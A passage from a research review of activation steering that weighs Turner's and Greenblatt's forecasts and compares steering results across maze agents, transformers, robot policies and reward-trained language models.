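Turner made his 2024 remark in response to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chat model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. He returned to the first maze post to "claim the points" for his forecast. He recalled giving a 60% chance, based on a few mazes, that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models. In a note added to the post, he wrote that the conjecture now seemed true and called it his most successful prediction ever, made while many colleagues were incredulous.

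The original 60% was for something less ambitious, a quick change to a language model's values, and Turner explicitly distinguished this at the time from the technique working well. Golden Gate Claude is also an odd choice of evidence. Anthropic produced it by amplifying a feature found by training a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, which takes far more work than subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, and an obsession with a bridge has little relevance to safety. The note also cites results on GPT-2 and Llama 2, which are better evidence because they show that simple vectors can influence behaviours people care about. It is doubtful that this influence is deep, because later tests often found inputs on which a vector shifted behaviour in the wrong direction.

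Still, the attention that steering later received counts in Turner's favour. He publicly predicted that work on a mouse in a maze would lead to it, when few people would have expected that and he could easily have been wrong.

### What Ryan Greenblatt argued

Greenblatt doubted that steering adds much to ordinary training, though he didn't deny that it works. The argument began in 2023 under Nina Rimsky's post *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Rimsky, who later published as Panickssery, had made a sycophancy vector for the chat version of Llama 2. Adding it made the model agree with users more and answer less truthfully. Turner commented that the method had reduced sycophancy beyond whatever Meta's fine-tuning had achieved, and predicted that steering would bring further gains even in a fine-tuned model.

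Greenblatt replied that Meta had probably never trained against obvious sycophancy. He thought it would mostly go away if Meta told the people rating the model's answers to look out for flattery, showed them a few examples, and trained on prompts that tend to elicit it. In his view, training on human feedback is inadequate only where people can't recognise the bad answers, and they can easily recognise this kind of flattery. He saw steering as another way to make a model behave more like one set of examples and less like another, and saw no particular reason for it to generalise better than fine-tuning.

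Greenblatt at first expected steering to need about as much data as normal training, but he changed his mind after Turner pointed him to experiments by Liu and colleagues in which it needed less. Later work also supports the case for steering's efficiency. Adila and Cooper (2025), in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, note that one trained method of editing activations can match LoRA with 15 to 65 times fewer trainable parameters. That is an argument for steering as a more efficient kind of training, but Greenblatt's doubt was about whether it could improve on training done well.

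Turner's Llama 2 post reported a test of this disagreement. The team fine-tuned models on the same multiple-choice questions that produced the sycophancy vector, then had Claude 2 judge their free-form answers. For increasing sycophancy, steering added to the effect of fine-tuning. Turner and Greenblatt had argued about reducing it, and there each method alone brought sycophancy to about zero, leaving nothing for the other to improve. One commenter concluded that Greenblatt had been "exactly spot on". Turner answered that he had predicted added benefits, not a win over fine-tuning, and that the test was too easy to show either. He was right about the test, but this also left his prediction unconfirmed for reducing sycophancy.

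Turner had also predicted that steering would beat prompts containing a few examples. Commenters found that in the larger model, the prompts increased sycophancy more than the vector did. The vector was better at reducing sycophancy, but that comparison was poor because the prompts meant to discourage it seemed to increase it slightly. Rimsky agreed that better prompts would have made a fairer test.

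Greenblatt later stated his position more precisely. He described a case where developers care about some score, have plenty of data, train on many good demonstrations, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the score further. He would be "pretty surprised" if steering could then raise it again.

### The Gemini result as a test

The Gemini project came close to testing this. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, adding a steering vector to a model fine-tuned with LoRA raised TruthfulQA accuracy about 1.5 percentage points above LoRA alone. The standard error was 1.7 points, so the gain may have been noise. On the second version, the combination brought no improvement.

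In the 2025 post about the project, written with Kurzeja, Turner said that Greenblatt's scepticism had predicted this outcome more strongly than his own view had, and asked that Greenblatt get the credit. In a comment, Turner said he had felt an urge to explain the bad results away. Losing a bet, whose terms he didn't give, had hurt him most, and he had made himself say aloud that Greenblatt had been "more right".

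The result fits Greenblatt's forecast but is a fairly weak test of it. LoRA had far less training data than he described, and it scored so high on the second version that a vector could add little, much as in the sycophancy test. Several independent comparisons in which prompting and fine-tuning beat steering vectors support his view more strongly.

### How much a few forecasts can show

Turner expected simple vectors to change what language models do, and Greenblatt expected that developers who trained or prompted their models well would gain little from such vectors. These forecasts are compatible, and on the evidence so far both were largely right. Turner and colleagues came closer to the actual disagreement when they presented steering as a way to bring out abilities that prompting and fine-tuning miss. Neither Turner nor Greenblatt seems to have published a probability for that claim.

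A single success is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the language-model claim came true, someone who gave it 65% did better than someone who gave it 35% by a factor of only 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. Against a sceptic who gave it 10%, the factor would be 6.5. Turner recalls plenty of scepticism, but the sceptics' probabilities aren't available. The readers who gave probabilities were more confident than he was, but they were answering an easier question and knew that the team was already working on GPT-2.

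Turner also had a stake in the outcome. He helped invent the method, wrote the questions, was to help judge the answers and later assessed his own record. He published his numbers early, including the fall to 35%, which protects against some of the resulting bias but not against choosing afterwards which success to count. His concession to Greenblatt is more persuasive than his claim of credit, because he had an incentive to read the Gemini results the other way.

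## Whether differences in architecture block the inference

The 2023 forecasts applied evidence from a convolutional network, the maze agent, to transformers. Four differences between the two could undermine that inference. The maze agent's activations form a map and it has no attention, both of which should make it easier to steer than a language model. It also lacks a persistent residual stream, which should make it harder to steer. Finally, a language model takes its own output as input, which could help steering or undo it. Several networks share features with both, so researchers can partly test each difference.

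### Naming a place without a grid

Edits to the maze and Sokoban agents could target a specific square because the activations are laid out like the board. Language models have no such grid for honesty or tone, which suggests that edits this precise won't transfer to them.

Transformers that solve mazes written as text are a useful test because the task is spatial but the input is not laid out as a grid. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained two such networks, with 1.2 and 9.6 million weights, to predict the next token. Each text lists the openings between neighbouring squares in random order, then gives the start, the target and the shortest path. Every square has its own token, and the network has to learn which squares are next to each other. In the larger network, linear probes could reconstruct the maze's walls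 from the activations at the single token that marks the beginning of the path. The network had learned a map, but stored it as many directions in activation space at one token position instead of spreading it over a grid.

The map in such networks proved harder to edit than to read. Earlier attempts to change the networks with probe directions had struggled, according to *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). Spies and colleagues trained two networks of about 19 million weights, Stan and Terry, and looked for features with sparse autoencoders instead. In both networks, attention heads in the first layer gather information about the two squares of each opening at the semicolon that follows them in the text. In Terry, a single feature then represents each opening. Switching on one of these features at every semicolon could make Terry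 choose a path through an opening that the maze didn't have.

Stan represents each opening with two features, one specific to that opening and one active at semicolons generally. Spies and colleagues think this explains the earlier failures, because adding a single probe direction would disturb both. Switching on only the specific feature worked in 35% of cases.

Stan and Terry are both transformers trained on the same kind of maze. They differ mainly in how they encode token positions and in their number of attention heads. If such small differences can determine whether one direction represents one fact, then knowing whether a network is a transformer or a convolutional network is a rather coarse guide to its steerability.

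A grid is therefore unnecessary, but it greatly reduces the number of directions to find. In Sokoban, one vector works for every square, whereas in Terry each of the 60 possible openings in a 6-by-6 maze has its own direction. Spies and colleagues could find these directions because they knew what an opening was and could label thousands of examples. Nobody has a comparable list of the facts a language model might represent for a concept like sycophancy.

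Spatial layout does not separate small agents from language models very neatly either. Bush and colleagues expect their assumption that each concept is represented at its own square to fail for agents built from fully connected layers, such as the two-route gridworld policy. And a transformer can have a spatial layout if its designers divide the input that way. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the chess engine Leela uses a transformer with one token for each square of the board.

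Convolutional networks can also respond to edits that aren't specific to a location. The chess vectors for forks, pins and skewers contain 64 numbers for each block of the Maia network, evidently one per channel and the same on every square. Results like these are more relevant to a niceness vector in a language model than results from writing a false cheese location into channel 55.

### A direct route to the output

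In his follow-up post, Turner found it mysterious that the cheese vector worked in a network without "a persistent residual stream". The maze policy does have short residual connections, and the team applied its vectors just after one of them. But some later layers have no such bypass, so the vector can't reach the output in its original form.

In a transformer it can. If F_k is what layer k adds to the stream, the final activations are

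h_final = h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + F_(ℓ+2) + … + F_L

Adding αv to h_ℓ changes the final state from h_final to h_final + αv, plus any changes the edit causes in the later layers' contributions. Each later layer can read the vector, which remains in the final state unless those layers happen to write −αv. By this argument, the maze agent was a harder case than a transformer, so success there should have raised expectations for transformers.

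A second Sokoban agent allows a fairly clean test. Bush and colleagues trained it on the same game, by the same procedure and for as long as their main recurrent agent, but built it from 24 residual blocks with no memory. Each block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which passes through the whole network, though imperfectly, because each block then sets negative values to zero.

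Probes again decoded the planned moves at individual squares, most accurately at about the tenth layer for box moves and about the sixteenth for the agent's own moves. Yet steering worked best in the first layer, where it was very successful on both the agent-route and the box-route levels. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan there and refines it afterwards. The residual stream may also contribute, since it makes an edit in the first layer available to 23 later blocks.

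The agent with residual connections needed edits four times as strong as the main recurrent agent did, which is not what one would expect if a residual stream makes steering easier. But Bush and colleagues needed the same factor of four for another recurrent agent, which has nine layers. Both of these agents run through their layers once per move, whereas the main agent does so three times, and that difference may matter more than the residual connections. Another possible explanation is that activations are larger in the two networks that needed stronger edits.

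Steering doesn't require a residual stream. Poupart and colleagues steered both the gridworld policy, which has no residual connections, and Maia, which consists of residual blocks. There is also little sign that a residual stream makes steering more reliable. Vectors backfired far more often in Llama 2 than in the maze agent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if transformers were easier to steer, although the behaviours are too different for a fair comparison.

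### What a vector does to attention

In 2023, one of Turner's readers thought that attention might break the method "in some hard-to-fix way". The worry was reasonable because attention determines how much each earlier token affects the model's computation, and a vector that disrupted this could prevent the model from using the relevant parts of the text.

For each token i, an attention head computes a query q_i, and for each token j that it can draw on, a key k_j and a value x_j. The score for drawing on token j is

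s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of the lists. The head converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the values. Only differences between scores affect the weights. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 7 and 5.

Now suppose a steering vector added at every token changes every query by a, every key by b and every value by c. (This leaves out the rescaling that transformers apply before attention, and any adjustment for position.) Each score, before dividing by √d, becomes

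(q_i + a) · (k_j + b) = q_i · k_j + a · k_j + (q_i · b + a · b)

The last bracket is the same for every j, so it doesn't affect the weights. *DISCO* (2025) includes a proof that adding a fixed vector to the keys leaves attention unchanged. Only a · k_j can change the weights. Because the weights sum to 1, adding c to every value adds exactly c to their weighted average. A steering vector can therefore pass through attention without changing the attention weights.

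In practice, steering seems to depend little on changes in attention scores. When Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, held all attention scores at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three model families.

Attention matters more when the vector is added only to the queries, since it can then act only by redirecting attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied this kind of steering in *Don't Lose Focus*. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention, and steering often shifted attention away from them. Stronger steering shifted attention further, and the models got worse at reasoning and at retrieving information from the text. Removing every part of the vector that redirected attention restored these abilities but largely eliminated the steering.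 Luo and colleagues therefore removed only the parts that drew attention away from the heavily attended tokens, which cut the damage by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) gives an example closer to the mouse and its cheese, in which a language model had to plan a route across a grid. The researchers edited the model's queries to favour a short, safe or long route. When they steered towards the long route, attention to the goal square fell from 0.312 to 0.115. The researchers suggest this encouraged the model to wander through the interior of the grid instead of heading straight for the goal.

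Language models without standard attention provide the most direct test of the forecaster's worry. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied Contrastive Activation Addition to Mamba and RWKV, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. They compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, after fine-tuning both on the same chat data. Mamba's responses to steering were somewhat smaller for many of the seven behaviours, whereas they should have been larger if attention were a serious obstacle. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and neither model responded much to the sycophancy vector.

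RWKV also responded less than Llama 2, but more consistently, as Llama's response sometimes reversed when the coefficient grew. Those two models differ in training as well as architecture, and RWKV uses a simplified form of attention, so the comparison with Mamba is better evidence about architecture. Paulo and colleagues had expected the compact memory of Mamba and RWKV to make them easier to steer, and they could steer both models by editing it. But editing both the memory and the residual stream had only a slightly larger effect than editing the residual stream alone, perhaps because the residual-stream edit had already changed the memory.

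So attention did not block the inference from the mouse to language models. But it added a side effect, losing track of long text, that the maze experiments couldn't have revealed because the mouse has no text to process.

### Rereading and correcting

Llama-3.3-70B sometimes abandoned a steered answer partway through, which the mouse had no comparable way to do. This suggests that feedback from a model's own output makes it harder to steer. The feedback could also make steering easier, because the model continues from the steered text it has already written.

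Results from the maze transformers suggest that being able to reread earlier steps isn't enough for a network to correct its mistakes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested their larger network, without steering, on 6-by-6 mazes with a single correct path, and it produced exactly that path in 82.4% of them. Also accepting paths that took a wrong turn and backtracked, without passing through walls, raised the figure only to 84.0%, so at most about one faulty path in eleven was a wrong turn followed by a legal correction. Nearly all paths still reached the target, often by going through a wall. The network could read the earlier part of its path, but its training examples contained only shortest paths, so it had never encountered a mistake followed by its correction.

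Feedback causes a different problem for robots, which often need a specific amount of a behaviour. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that a fixed coefficient often makes a robot overcorrect or oscillate, because the vector keeps pushing after the behaviour has changed enough. In one of their tests, fixed steering increased height as intended but left the success rate low. They instead adjust the coefficient during the task. The cheese vector worked without this adjustment because there is no point at which the mouse ignores the cheese too much.

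This difficulty comes more from the task than from the transformer. Das and colleagues steered much smaller networks that controlled quadrotors, and a fixed vector ruined the quadrotors' formations for a similar reason. Steering a small agent can therefore reveal the difficulty in advance, provided that the task requires continuous adjustment.

### Steering transformers that control robots

Babu and colleagues worked with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models use a large pretrained transformer to act in a physical environment, so they share something with both language models and the mouse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first framework for steering them through their activations, and used it on a simulated robot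 and a real arm. But Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues warn in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that findings from language models "do not trivially transfer", partly because many vision-language-action models add a separate component that generates movements by a different process.

COAST, the method that failed in the gridworld, edits that component. Miao and colleagues suspect that the transformer often represents the task correctly and the movement component fails to use that information. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports similar evidence. Probes recovered the relevant information with over 99% accuracy, so the fault seemed to lie later, in the part that produces actions.

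To build the edit, COAST records activations from 15 attempts at a task and gives each direction a score between 0 and 1 for how much the activations vary along it. It does this separately for successes and failures. If both sets vary along the same directions, with scores p for success and n for failure, the combined score is

c = 1 / (1/p + 1/(1 − n) − 1)

and the edit multiplies the activations in that direction by 1 − β + βc, where β sets the strength. A direction with p = 0.9 and n = 0.1 gets c = 0.82, and with β = 0.3 it keeps 95% of its size. A direction that varies equally in both, with p = n = 0.9, gets c = 0.10 and keeps 73%.

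The table shows average success rates for the version of COAST that uses one edit throughout. LIBERO-10, MetaWorld and RoboCasa are sets of simulated manipulation tasks.

| Policy and tasks | Unsteered | Contrastive addition | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 76% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 62% | 71% | 84% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69% | 79% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 71% | 71% | 82% |
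| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 45% |

Fitting a separate edit for each step in generating a movement raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-10 further, to 80%. On a real robot, COAST improved π0.5's success by an average of 40% across three tasks, with 15 trials per task.

The gains are large and appear in every row, but the conditions favoured steering. Fully trained models rarely fail on LIBERO and MetaWorld, so Miao and colleagues used versions from early in fine-tuning. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each task. They report 30 test attempts per task, yet almost all of π0.5's success rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, as they would be with 15 attempts. Their evidence that an edit made for one task helps with another also needs checking, because they report that a borrowed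 edit added 80 percentage points on a LIBERO task with an unsteered success rate of 60%, which would put success at 140%.

### Why COAST and the gridworld don't isolate architecture

COAST worked in π0.5 and failed in a network with 484 weights, but this does not show that it needs a large transformer, because the two tests also used it for different purposes. The robot policies were failing at tasks they were already attempting, and COAST compared their successes with their failures. The gridworld policy nearly always reached its goal. Poupart and colleagues excluded the failures and used COAST to compare two kinds of success, aiming to change which one the policy favoured. Weakening distractions may help a policy complete a task it is already attempting without making it favour one good route over another.

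The table also shows that results vary widely by method within the same architecture. Contrastive addition gained at most 10 percentage points in the robot policies, and nothing in one case. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the difference between success and failure. In π0.5, that difference occupies about 1% of the 1,024 dimensions they edited, or roughly ten directions, and contrastive addition uses only one. The edited layer in the gridworld has only 16 activations, which leaves much less room for a set of directions that affect the outcome and a larger set that don't.

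One architectural difference beyond the four discussed above probably does matter. π0.5 and π0-FAST both have a partly formed action among their inputs, which helps because their activations can then reflect the action being chosen. The gridworld policy has no such input, so its activations at the fork are identical whichever way it is about to turn, and the contrast between them is zero. π0.5 starts each movement from random noise and refines it over several steps, and COAST reads the activations during this refinement. Two attempts at the same task could therefore differ internally before the robot has moved, even with the same scene in view. π0-FAST produces movements as a series of tokens, so its later activations reflect the tokens already chosen. A language model about to choose the first word of an answer has no partly formed answer among its inputs, so in that respect it is closer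 to the gridworld policy than to π0.5.

Separating these explanations would require experiments that change one thing at a time. Researchers could use COAST to make π0.5 prefer one of two routes that both succeed, or apply it to a small policy that often fails. To test the effect of architecture, they could train a small transformer and a small fully connected network on the two-route grid with the same rewards, then steer both with vectors made in the same way from the same runs.

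## Whether differences in training signal block the inference

The mouse and a language model also differ greatly in what they learned from training, and giving two architectures the same rewards would not test the effect of that difference. Training by reward on one game strengthens only computations that earn more reward in that game. The mouse has to locate the cheese, the walls and the top-right corner, and would gain nothing from representing much else. Predicting text requires a network to represent far more. The next word may depend on whether the writer is angry, joking or lying, so a network that represents such traits predicts better, and a steering vector can then strengthen a trait the network already represents. If this is right, the mouse was a hard case for steering, so successes in steering it should carry over to language models, but failures to steer small agents may not.

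The argument combines two differences, one between reward and prediction and the other between narrow and varied training data. The networks in the steering experiments so far don't cover every combination:

| How the network learned | One game or puzzle | Text of many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Maze transformers, Maia chess networks | GPT-2-XL |
| Reward from the start | Mouse, Heist, Sokoban and gridworld agents | none |
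| Prediction, then reward | none | Llama 2 chat |

The most useful addition would be a network trained by reward from the start on material as varied as human writing. Such a network would probably be impractical to train, because an untrained network would almost never write anything that deserved a reward.

### Why predicting tokens might produce linear directions

The main theoretical account comes from Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They assume that a text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and that the next token settles the rest. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open until the next token, "king" or "queen". The model turns each text x into a list of final activations f(x), has a list g(y) for each token y, and makes the probability of y proportional to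 exp(f(x)·g(y)). Therefore

ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · [g(king) − g(queen)]

Suppose gender is independent of the other concepts and the model has learned the correct probabilities. Then the left side is the same for every text that leaves gender open, and it is the same for "man" and "woman" as for "king" and "queen". So g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have equal products with every such f(x). Gender is then a single direction, since the two vectors can differ only in directions that none of those texts use.

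Independence is a strong assumption, and Jiang and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't need it. When a text does settle the gender, the wrong token should have a probability of zero. That would take an infinite difference in scores, so training keeps widening the difference. They prove that, in a simplified version of this problem with f held fixed, gradient descent turns the differences between the two tokens' vectors towards the same direction for all such pairs. Linear directions also appeared in simulations, and Llama 2 matched some of the theory's predictions. They conclude that linearity comes from learning conditional probabilities and isn't specific to any architecture.

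Some of this may apply to policies trained by reward. Suppose a policy has two actions, and the right one earns a reward of 1 and has probability p = σ(z), where z is the right action's score minus the other's. Prediction training raises ln p, which changes with z at the rate 1 − p. Reward training raises p, which changes at the rate p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 these rates are 0.10 and 0.09, so a policy that is already mostly right gets almost the same push from either signal. At p = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.0099, so reward training gives a much weaker push early on, when the policy is mostly wrong.

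The other assumptions fit policies badly. Jiang and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the next token reveals the value of every concept. Revealing m concepts takes at least 2^m tokens, so the mouse's five actions can reveal at most two, and "up" doesn't reveal whether there is cheese in the maze. The theory also concerns the final activations, whereas the cheese vector worked halfway through the network. The theory therefore predicts, at most, tidy directions for the mouse's actions and doesn't explain the cheese vector. Language models don't fit the assumptions perfectly either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can reveal at most 14 concepts and no single token reveals whether an answer is honest.

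### Steering vectors shaped only by reward

Language models allow a partial test of the training signal, because reward can be the only thing that shapes a steering vector. In the experiments of *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, a model wrote several solutions to each maths problem, and a solution earned a reward if it gave the right answer in a box. Training adjusted one vector per layer and left all the weights alone. The comparison was full fine-tuning, which used the same rewards to change every weight. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH contains harder ones. The table shows the percentage solved after training on problems of the same kind:

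| Model | GSM8K: start | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | MATH: start | Full fine-tuning | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 |

The vectors recovered 80% to 116% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Some of that gain probably comes from better formatting. Two of the models start near zero, most likely because they seldom put their answers in a box.

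To see what the vectors did, the researchers compared them with the directions for individual output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector at layer 2 pointed towards programming terms and people's names, the one at layer 17 towards words about correctness, and the one at layer 30 towards connectives such as "because" and "therefore". The comparison is a rough guide, especially at layer 2, because it ignores what later layers do with the vector.

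In their later work, Sinii and colleagues trained vectors one layer at a time and tested each on six maths benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone closed more than half of the gap to full training. Starting every answer with "To" produced about three-quarters of that vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier did better and worked mainly through the final layer's MLP, leaving the attention pattern almost unchanged. The effects of vectors at still earlier layers gradually changed direction as they passed through the network, and ended up nearly at right angles to the vectors trained at later layers. So training by reward improved the answers in different ways at different depths.

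Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, tested how well fixed vectors can reproduce the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained one vector per layer to make the original model imitate a copy trained with reinforcement learning. Across five models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the copy's gain on most tasks in maths, science, coding and instruction following. The vectors were much worse at imitating models that hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning, and in some settings they failed completely.

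If reward were the obstacle, we would expect the opposite. But Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the teacher's behaviour is from the student's. Vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well when the two behaved similarly, and the vectors fell behind first as the gap widened. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning is easy to imitate when the training changes a capable model only a little. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the mouse, whose whole behaviour came from reward.

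Fixed vectors also worked poorly near the output. Cai and colleagues tried letting the strength vary with each token's activations:

h′ = h + σ(a·h) b

Here *b* is the steering direction and σ(a·h) sets its strength. Varying the strength helped at all four late layers tested, while a fixed-strength version with the same number of trained values did not reproduce the improvement. For a similar reason, the quadrotors needed edits that adapt to the situation.

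Training also found more than one useful direction. On a science task, Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each at right angles to all earlier sets. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%. (Sinii and colleagues tried two such replacements at single layers, and neither performed as well as the original vector.) The useful directions lay mostly where activations normally vary little. A contrast between two sets of examples may miss them, because larger, irrelevant differences can dominate the average.

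### What reinforcement learning changes inside a language model

The close match between vectors and fine-tuning would make sense if reinforcement learning mostly strengthened abilities the model already had. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for this strengthening in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, so the team trained one autoencoder on activations from every stage of training.

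Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest change grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. Features for arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps became more active, while features for the things and units in the problem became less active. Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model:

| | Original model | Original model, steered | After reinforcement learning |
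|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Required format used | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The share of answers that were correct in any format changed only modestly, so steering mainly put answers in a form the grader could read. Du and colleagues also identified features that the model needs for arithmetic reasoning. Removing them sharply reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain. They infer that reasoning depends on a computation that continues from step to step, which a fixed vector can't supply. Much longer training did raise accuracy regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%, and steering seems least able to match this part of the gain.

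Another of their tests supports the argument from breadth. They collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, so training had made existing successes more common. An untrained maze policy has no comparable abilities for reward to strengthen.

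Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, steered a copy of Qwen2.5-3B that had been trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. They used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so that one set of features describes both. They applied it to the original model and the copy, reserving some features for each model alone. Strengthening a single feature reserved for the copy raised the rate at which the copy named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. The feature responds to the markers around a tool call.

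That effect is large, but it comes from the best of many settings on only 40 prompts, and Shportko and colleagues did not repeat it on new ones. The copy also seems to have been close to calling tools already. It named a correct tool on 19% of 100 test prompts, and replacing its activations with the crosscoder's approximation of them raised this to 50% on average, without strengthening any feature. Strengthening the copy's own features together with shared ones also worked poorly, with a gain of at most 35 points. Even so, the result shows that training by reward can leave a language model very easy to steer along one direction.

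### Training with the vector switched on

Further training can also make a vector less effective. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. This method learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Some of the pairs taught models to comply with harmful requests. To counter this, the team added a refusal vector to the activations for the preferred answers during training. Afterwards the same vector had less effect on refusals. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker, but the drop was smaller.

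A one-layer example shows how this could happen. Let the score for refusing be w·(h + αv), where *w* holds the weights that read the activations. If the data favour complying, a training step of size η lowers that score by changing the weights to

w′ = w − η(h + αv)

The vector's effect per unit of coefficient was w·v, and it is now

w′·v = w·v − η h·v − ηα‖v‖²

The last term appears only when the vector is applied during training, and it shrinks the effect whenever α is positive. Bhalla and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a model may learn to work around the vector when the training data favor the opposite behavior. They got better results by adding the vector to the rejected answers instead. Some of those answers were refusals, and because the vector accounted for the refusing, training had less need to unlearn refusal.

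Ordinary post-training seems to do less damage. When Sinii and colleagues added reward-trained vectors from base versions of Qwen and Llama to the instruction-tuned versions, the vectors produced 55% to 94% of the gain that those models got from their own vectors. However, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did without steering, and contrasts that worked on Gemini 1.0 apparently failed on 1.5.

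The arithmetic above doesn't depend on text or on preference pairs. If someone kept training the mouse with the cheese vector subtracted, and still rewarded it for reaching the cheese, the vector should gradually lose its effect. The experiment would take little compute, and a positive result would be a useful warning for developers who want to keep a steering vector on while training a model.

### Changing what a reward-trained agent practises

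The experiments on language models can't show how training data affect steering in a network that learned only from reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*. They trained small convolutional networks to reach cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid and varied how often each starting position occurred.

Their main tool, the susceptibility, estimates how practising one starting position more often would affect the complexity of some part C of the network. They sample many sets of weights *w* near the trained weights w*, favouring those with low regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible reward. The susceptibility for starting position *s* is

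χ_C(s) = −Cov( [G(w) − G(w*)] δ_C(w), G_s(w) − G(w) )

G is the average regret, G_s is the regret in games that start from *s*, and δ_C restricts the first term to changes in part C. More practice from *s* should make part C simpler if the value is negative and more complex if it is positive.

When every starting position was equally common, 79% of 101 networks had one or two sides of the cheese from which the susceptibilities were distinctly low, though the sides varied between networks. To test whether this mattered, Elliott and colleagues subtracted the activations for one cheese position from those for its mirror image on the other side of the mouse. They then added a growing fraction of the difference until the network's preferred move no longer led to the cheese. Adding the full difference reproduces the mirrored activations, so the fraction needed should be at most 1. In the last layer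 before the action scores, the fraction needed was on average 0.076 higher for the low-susceptibility sides than for the others, and it was higher in 76% of the networks.

Changing the mix of training games changed which side had low susceptibility to steering. With uniform training, the right-hand side was the only low-susceptibility side in about 15% of networks. This rose to 60% when an extra 20% of games started with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, and to 77% with an extra 30%. The difference in resistance to steering was also much more consistent in networks where the extra games had made the right-hand side the low-susceptibility one. The architecture, algorithm and reward stayed the same, so the training games alone changed how strongly the network had to be steered. This fits the earlier puzzling result that adding the cheese vector worked in the mouse networks for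 *n* = 6 but not for *n* = 5.

But susceptibilities only partly predicted how networks responded to steering. Elliott and colleagues trained another group of networks with extra games with the cheese in the top-left corner. These networks resisted steering more when the mouse was directly to the right of the cheese or directly below it, even when their susceptibilities did not mark those positions as special. In the uniformly trained networks, the test detected special sides in 80 of 101 networks early in training but in only 2 of 97 at the end, although the difference in resistance persisted.

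Elliott and colleagues suggest extending the method to the reinforcement learning that chat models receive, where a prompt replaces the starting position and a reward model scores the answer. The definition carries over fairly easily. There is also evidence that susceptibilities can be informative in language models. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used them to find 510 interpretable clusters in a model with 14 million weights. About half of the clusters matched sparse autoencoder features, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But those models had learned only to predict text, so evaluating each sampled set of weights took little more than a forward pass. Measuring regret requires the model to write whole answers. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and propose looking for substitutes that need less.

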